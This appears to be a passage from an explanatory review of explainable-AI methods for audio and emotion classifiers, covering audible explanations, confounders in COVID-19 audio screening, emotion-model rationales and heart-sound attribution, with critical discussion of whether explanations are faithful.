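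A second test removed the highest-scoring features instead of keeping them. Removing the top 1% of the embedding cut keyword accuracy to 20.4%, while removing a random 1% left it at 85.0%. For emotion, removing the top 10% cut accuracy to 22.1%, while removing a random 10% left it at 90.6%. The emotion classifier therefore needed the features the method had found, but they were not enough on their own, since keeping only them gave 21.9% accuracy (see the table). Someone who heard only that 10% would miss much of what the classifier used.

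With the top 10% removed, the classifier labelled most clips neutral. Akman and colleagues take this as a sign that the method had picked out the emotion, which is reasonable, though the classifier might also default to "neutral" when it loses its best evidence. They also generated an explanation for the word "rain" spoken in a happy voice and judged that it kept the emotion, while the leftover sound looked more like a neutral "rain". They compared spectrograms to judge this, although they put sample sounds online.

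The fidelity scores are also limited because the researchers gave the selected embedding straight to the classifier, whereas a listener hears the audio decoded from it. EnCodec learned to rebuild ordinary recordings, so when it decodes an embedding that is partly speech and partly noise, it might blur an important feature or add a sound that matches none of the features. Developers could check for this by feeding the finished clip back into the classifier, as with an audible counterfactual.

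### Filling the gaps with plausible sound

*Improving Audio Explanations Using Audio Language Models* (Akman, Sun and Schuller, 2025) presents the second method, which fills the gaps left by removed features with alternatives that suit the context. An audio language model can do this because it has learned which sounds tend to follow which, much as a text model predicts the next word. The code in glam-imperial's *AudioXLM* uses AudioGen, a sound generator from Meta. It includes scripts that measure fidelity on the same keyword and emotion data, and one that checks how well speech-recognition software can transcribe the emotion explanations. The transcription check is useful because a listener will struggle with an explanation in which the words are garbled.

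Plausible replacements should make the fidelity test fairer, because the classifier no longer has to classify a recording full of holes or noise. But they can also hide how much a word mattered. Suppose a woman speaks sadly throughout a sentence and the system removes one word to test its importance. A good generator will match the tone of the rest and fill the gap with another sad-sounding word. The prediction won't change, so the removed word will seem unimportant even if the classifier had relied on it.

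Listeners face a more direct risk, because a generated explanation might contain a wheeze that fits the surrounding coughs but never came from the patient, and a doctor might write it down as a symptom. CoughLIME's loudness method avoids this by playing only sounds that the patient made. In an emotion explanation, a generated sigh could persuade a listener that the speaker was sad. The more realistic the generator, the harder such additions are to notice. A player could reduce the risk by letting the user mute the generated parts or switch to the original recording.

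Generated sound also does not explain what the features mean. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* criticises most work on explaining audio models for not describing in human terms what a model's hidden representations encode. The EnCodec method searches those representations but still gives the listener a clip without a description, so the listener has to guess which quality of the voice it is meant to demonstrate.

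### Do people understand them better?

None of these fidelity scores involves a listener, so an explanation can score well and still mean nothing to the end user. *Audio Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 review by Akman and Schuller, lists justifying predictions to that user among the main purposes of explanation, along with transparency and debugging.

Wullenweber and colleagues left tests with medical and lay users to future work. The EnCodec study included none, and AudioXLM's evaluation scripts rely on software rather than people. Schuller has also worked on explanations in words. *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses language models that process several kinds of data to explain decisions about whether a voice is fake.

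Other researchers tested audible explanations on people using AudioMNIST, their set of 30,000 recordings of spoken English digits. They trained networks to recognise the digit or the speaker's sex, then scored the parts of each recording with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a decision back through a network one layer at a time. They turned the scores into "audible heatmaps", which were easier to interpret than visual explanations in their user study. This directly supports the claim that sound suits audio models. The result may not extend to medical recordings, though, because few people know what to listen for in a diseased cough, while spoken digits are familiar.

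Zhang and Lim's participants judged emotions best with comparison clips and a table of vocal cues. When asked how helpful each explanation had been, they rated every type above no explanation, although the heat map's advantage was marginal (p = 0.044). They gave high ratings even to the combination of all three types, which had not improved their judgements. Their confidence was about the same whichever explanation they received. A hospital that surveyed its staff about an explanation tool could therefore get good ratings for one that did not improve their decisions.

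Some participants' comments show how explanations can go wrong. One thought the coloured bar of the heat map tracked changes in tone, when it actually marked the moments that influenced the model's prediction. Another found the bar helpful but then chose the wrong emotion. In a smaller study, 14 people thought aloud as they worked. Many called the comparison clips intuitive, but one listened to several, trusted her own hearing and answered "neutral" for a sad voice.

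Zhang and Lim also measured which vocal differences people could hear. The results suggested that listeners can most easily check claims about speaking rate and shrillness, and least easily check claims about pauses and variation in pitch. This is a problem for mental health uses, because earlier research links long pauses and a flat pitch to depression. If an explanation played a patient's voice as evidence of either, many listeners might be unable to tell whether it was right, though trained clinicians may do better.

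In a pilot, Zhang and Lim showed participants the model's answer and asked them to verify it. Participants tended to copy the answer without studying the explanation, so the main experiment hid the answer. This made the experiment a better test of understanding but less like clinical practice, where the doctor usually sees the result first. The pilot suggests that some users will ignore even a good explanation.

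There is even less evidence from clinics. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (2026) systematically reviews 30 studies of deep-learning models that assess health from voice or speech. The studies came from a search of six databases for work published between January 2015 and February 2025, which found 1,348 separate records. None of the 30 explicitly had clinicians or other relevant experts evaluate the explanations. Most researchers interpreted the output themselves, and few measured whether explanations stayed consistent on data from elsewhere.

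The review's summary lists 15 explanation methods. Most present their results as pictures or tables, and none as audio. CoughLIME is absent, probably because the review covers voice and speech but not coughs. The reviewers share Zhang and Lim's doubts about spectrograms but note that speech-language pathologists and audiologists learn to read them. These clinicians, who work most closely with voices, may therefore need audible explanations less than a family doctor or a patient does.

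## What have checks on these models shown about what they rely on?

CoughLIME could pick out the coughs that moved a classifier's score, but the classifier itself might have learned to detect something other than COVID-19. Schuller had helped to raise that possibility a year earlier, as last author of a comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Coppock, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 detection from audio*, asked whether COVID-19 really causes the patterns that such models learn. They gave seven reasons for doubt:

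- A model may only separate healthy people from people who are ill with something.
- Infected people may record themselves in different places, such as a clinic, and the background noise gives them away.
- Most participants knew their test result, which may have affected how they sounded.
- Many data sets relied on participants to report whether they were infected.
- Few teams released their code or data, so others could not repeat the work.
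- Infection rates differed by region, ethnicity and income, so signs of a speaker's background could stand in for the disease.
- If the same person appears in the training and test data, a model can recognise the voice and recall the label.

Several of these are confounders, meaning they are linked to both the recording and the label, so a model can score well without detecting the disease. An audible explanation could reveal the background noise, but nobody can tell from a clip whether its speaker also appears in the training data or whether the label was a participant's guess.

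The comment was partly self-criticism, since the promising results it cites include a pilot study by Schuller's own group. Coppock and colleagues still thought the evidence suggested that COVID-19 leaves identifiable traces in speech, coughs and breath. Perez-Espinosa, Timonet-Andreu and Andreu-Perez (2021), who had worked on one of the cough classifiers the comment cites, replied that the field now needed online trials to test how the technology performs in real life.

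### Why the COVID-19 classifiers looked so good

Schuller was one of 25 authors of a much larger study that came out of the British government's pandemic response. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) collected recordings of 67,842 adults reading a sentence aloud, exhaling sharply and coughing on purpose. They linked the recordings to laboratory (PCR) test results, which were positive for 23,514 of the adults.

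The best classifier used the spoken sentence and reached an AUC of 0.846. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen infected person a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one, so guessing gives 0.5. The result was in line with earlier work. The team found 93 papers reporting evidence that such classifiers could work, 44 of them with performance above 0.90.

The way the study recruited volunteers linked infection to symptoms. Most of those who came through NHS Test and Trace had taken a test because they felt ill. Others came through REACT, a survey that invited a random sample of people in England, and a larger share of them were uninfected. As a result, 96% of the infected volunteers had symptoms, compared with 27% of the uninfected ones, so a model could do well just by detecting that someone sounded ill.

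To remove that shortcut, the researchers built a matched test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people. The groups had the same mix of recruitment routes, genders, ten-year age bands and answers to six health questions, such as whether the person had a cough or sore throat. The table compares the audio classifier with a single question about whether the person has any symptoms.

| People tested | AUC, audio classifier | AUC, symptom question |
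|---|---|---|
| Volunteers as recruited | 0.846 | 0.85 |
| Simulated general population | 0.733 | 0.73 |
| Matched volunteers | 0.619 | 0.50 |

In the first two rows the classifier does about as well as the question, as expected if it mainly detects symptoms. Matching is designed to make the question useless, and the classifier then does only slightly better than guessing. Some of that remaining accuracy may come from unrecorded confounders, such as the room. The researchers replaced each infected person's sound features with those of the most similar uninfected person, which should have removed any trace of disease, but a simpler classifier's AUC fell only from 0.60 to 0.55. They call this evidence inconclusive.

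The study's title slightly overstates its results. In the simulated population, a model that used symptoms and demographic data scored 0.757, and adding audio raised the score to 0.787, a small but statistically significant gain. But when the team weighed infections prevented against needless isolation, neither version was better in every setting. On another group's data, predictions from symptoms scored 0.81 and predictions from audio scored 0.68.

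The researchers' code includes a demonstration in which people record themselves, receive a prediction and hear the parts of the recording that the model weighted most heavily. Suppose someone with an ordinary cold gets a high score from such a tool and hears a harsh cough played back. The explanation may be entirely faithful, because the cough did raise the score, and it makes the result seem sound because people know that COVID-19 causes coughing. But the cough shows only that the person is ill. About two thirds of the study's volunteers with symptoms were infected. In the researchers' illustrative population, where 2% of people have the virus, about 6% of those with symptoms would be infected, mostly because infection is so much rarer there. The playback would be the same in both settings because it depends only on the model and the recording.

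Matching exposed the problem without anyone looking inside the model, but it required a record of each participant's symptoms, so Coppock and colleagues ask future teams to collect and share this information. Another option is to use recordings of the same people with and without an infection, as in *COVYT* (2022), a data set of speech from YouTube and TikTok. Identifying the speaker then doesn't help a model detect infection, though signs of tiredness or talk about being ill still could.

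### Do the stated reasons match the cues?

Emotion recognition models can also rely on shortcuts. *Reading Smiles* (Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested ten general models that handle images and text, and one specialised classifier, on 3,500 photographs of faces from the internet, with 500 for each of seven emotion labels. An annotator marked teeth as visible in 378 of the happy faces but only 112 of the neutral ones.

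Nearly all the models did worse when the teeth were hidden. The best model, GPT-4o, had an average recognition rate across the seven emotions of 56% with visible teeth and 45% without. The specialised classifier fell from 46% to 39%. The full results table lists GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, so it is unclear which one the team used, but both are far behind the models of 2026. Faces with visible teeth may also have stronger expressions, so these gaps do not prove that the teeth themselves made the difference. To test that, researchers would have to edit the teeth in or out of the same photograph.

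GPT-4o also had to report features of each face, such as the position of the eyebrows, and to rate how positive and how intense the emotion was. The reported features accounted for 72% of the variation in its positivity ratings and 77% in its intensity ratings. Raised eyebrows had the largest positive effect on positivity (+0.64), while visible teeth added only 0.08. Tsangko and colleagues reasonably see this as a sign of internal consistency, but it is weaker evidence that the model based its ratings on those features.

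The prompt is part of the problem because it included a sample answer for a happy face with visible teeth, raised eyebrows and a high positivity rating, and GPT-4o may partly have copied that pattern. The sample also listed the emotion before the features. If GPT-4o followed that order, it wrote "Happiness" before it described the mouth, and it may have made the description fit the label.

The mistakes fit that account too. GPT-4o sometimes reported teeth that were not visible, and it labelled most of those faces happy, including all the surprised ones. Its average recognition rate on them was only 32.9%. The researchers conclude that the hallucinated teeth made it more likely to answer "happy". But its plain accuracy on the same images was 61.4%, higher than the 50.1% when it correctly reported that the teeth were hidden. Since it called most of these faces happy and was right that often,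 many of them must have had "happy" as their correct label. It may have recognised a closed-mouth smile and then added the teeth to its description.

A better test is to change a supposed reason and see whether the answer changes. Tsangko and colleagues did this in their 2026 experiment when they reversed the written descriptions of a voice that they gave to Audio Flamingo 3. The model's score also fell when they swapped descriptions between recordings or replaced them at random, and it fell further as they corrupted more of them. Yet the model still scored slightly higher with false descriptions than with none. The researchers suspect that a structured list helps a little whatever it contains, which would mean that a model can benefit from a list of cues without using them as intended.

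On spontaneous German speech from children, correct descriptions raised the same model's score only from 25.3% to 26.9%. Random guessing among the five classes would score 20%, so there was little successful recognition to explain.

False descriptions may have had little effect because the model could still get the true pitch and energy from the recording. The model may also have made little use of the voice. Tsangko and colleagues note that audio models are good at transcription and may infer emotion partly from the words. A model could give a speaker's flat voice as its reason for labelling her sad when it had relied on her saying "I miss him". Researchers could test that reason by making the voice livelier and keeping the words the same.

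Even a cue that a model does use may be poor evidence of what someone feels. *Reading Smiles* cites psychological research in which people rated open-mouthed smiles as more positive and more intense. If the people who label photographs respond to visible teeth in this way, a model that does the same will match their labels and score well on the benchmark. But a depressed patient may smile at a nurse out of politeness. An attribution that highlights the smile would correctly show what the model used, but the nurse couldn't infer the patient's mood from it. In their ethics statement, Tsangko and colleagues warn that such models could misread people whose expressions are culturally or individually unusual.

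### When an explanation matches the textbook

Heart sounds allow a stricter comparison, because doctors know roughly which frequencies matter. The valves of a healthy heart make low sounds, mostly between 20 and 150 Hz. Murmurs, which come from turbulent blood flow, usually lie between 200 and 600 Hz. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-aligned frequency-domain explanations for heart sound classification*, built this knowledge into a classifier's training. They divided the sound into four bands and set the share of the attribution that each band ought to receive:

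| Band | Normal heart | Abnormal heart |
|---|---|---|
| 25–175 Hz | 70% | 15% |
| 175–390 Hz | 20% | 35% |
| 390–660 Hz | 10% | 50% |
| 660–1,000 Hz (mostly noise) | 0% | 0% |

During training, the program calculates how sensitive the output is to each point in the spectrogram, multiplies this by the energy at that point, and adds up the results in each band. This gives the actual shares p, which it compares with the expected shares π:

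D(p‖π) = Σ pₖ · log(pₖ / πₖ)

The divergence D is zero when the two sets of shares are the same. Training reduces a weighted sum of D and the usual classification error. On PhysioNet 2016, a public collection of 3,240 recordings, the average divergence fell from 1.85 to 0.20 for normal hearts and from 3.59 to 0.34 for abnormal ones.

The top band probably explains much of that drop. Its expected share is zero, and the formula divides by that share, with only a tiny constant to keep the result finite. With the paper's default constant, giving 10% of the attribution to the top band adds about 1.6 to D. Sun and colleagues also compared the attributions with deliberately wrong expectations. On abnormal recordings, the ordinary model scored about 3.6 against both the right and the wrong expectations, while the retrained model was closer to the wrong ones (about 0.17) than to the right ones (0.34).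 The researchers say the low figure comes from the model avoiding the noisy top band, and stress that it gave more weight to the middle bands for abnormal hearts, as intended. But the 390–660 Hz band received only about 20% of the attribution in those recordings, compared with the expected 50%.

They got better evidence by removing parts of the sound. With only the frequencies below about 390 Hz, the ordinary model detected 16% of the abnormal recordings and the retrained one 78%, so retraining had changed what the model used as well as how its attributions looked. But the retrained model had detected 87% with the full sound, so it lost only nine points without the higher frequencies, which should have supplied half the evidence. This suggests that it did not rely on murmurs as the textbook pattern implies.

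A closer match also does not guarantee a good diagnosis. On PhysioNet, accuracy rose from 92.9% to 94.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant in a validation set of 324 recordings. On CirCor DigiScope, a noisier collection mainly from children and young people, accuracy rose from 56.0% to 60.4%, but the retrained model still missed 73% of the abnormal recordings.

Sun and colleagues propose using the divergence as a "clinical consistency score", so that doctors treat a prediction as more reliable when its attributions match the expected pattern. This could mislead doctors, because the correct label isn't yet known in a clinic and the software would presumably have to use the pattern for whichever label the model predicted. If the model missed a murmur and predicted a normal heart, attributions in the lowest band would match the expected pattern, and the doctor might not listen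 again. A correct prediction about a rare condition with an unusual sound could look suspicious. The match is also less informative when the model has been trained to produce it. The researchers acknowledge that clinicians have not evaluated the explanations, and that nobody has verified whether better alignment makes the system more useful to them.

Attribution methods can also give different results for the same kind of model. In *Signal or noise*, van der Harst and van Es (2026) tested 12 methods on neural networks that classify electrocardiograms, using 873,710 recordings. Every network had an AUC above 0.95, but the methods' results correlated poorly with each other. Some maps still partly resembled the originals after the researchers randomised the networks' learned weights, so those maps can't have depended entirely on what the networks had learned. A doctor who chose the most familiar-looking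 map could end up with a method that reveals little about the model.

An attribution that looks wrong may be more useful, at least to a developer. *Patient-level validation of a foundation-model pipeline for pediatric lung sounds* (2026) describes a classifier whose decisions about normal breathing depended mostly on frequencies above the cut-off of the researchers' filter, where only faint traces of sound remained. Testing a model on new data can reveal a failure that no attribution has shown, but it doesn't reveal the cause. Giordano, Costa and colleagues, in *Quantifying Domain Shift in 3D-CNNs for Heart-Sound-Based Pulmonary Hypertension Detection*, report that their model's AUC fell from 0.89 on one data set to 0.48 on another, which is no better than guessing.

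### Written reasons for calling a voice fake

Li and colleagues tried to base a language model's written explanations on attribution evidence. They applied four attribution methods to fake-speech detectors, had one language model describe the resulting heat maps, and had another write the explanation from that description and the recording. Only parts of each recording were fake, so the researchers could check whether the explanation identified the right moment. The stated time range fell wholly inside a fake passage in 4.9% of cases without attributions and 49.2% with attributions based on a single main detector. Twenty people, who knew that every clip was fake, also rated the explanations with attributions as better supported by what they heard (3.75 out of 5, up from 1.75). But they most often chose a version that combined evidence from three detectors, and its time ranges were right in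 only 29.5% of cases. They had rated it the most specific, so they may have valued detail more than accuracy. The prompt also instructed the writing model to prioritize the audio and treat the attributions as supporting evidence, so its text need not match what the detectors used. In *VeriSpoof*, Xiao and Dang (2026) link the explanation more closely to the decision by having one model produce both. They limit the explanation to independently checkable statements and train the model on counterfactual examples so that its decision changes when someone edits the stated evidence.
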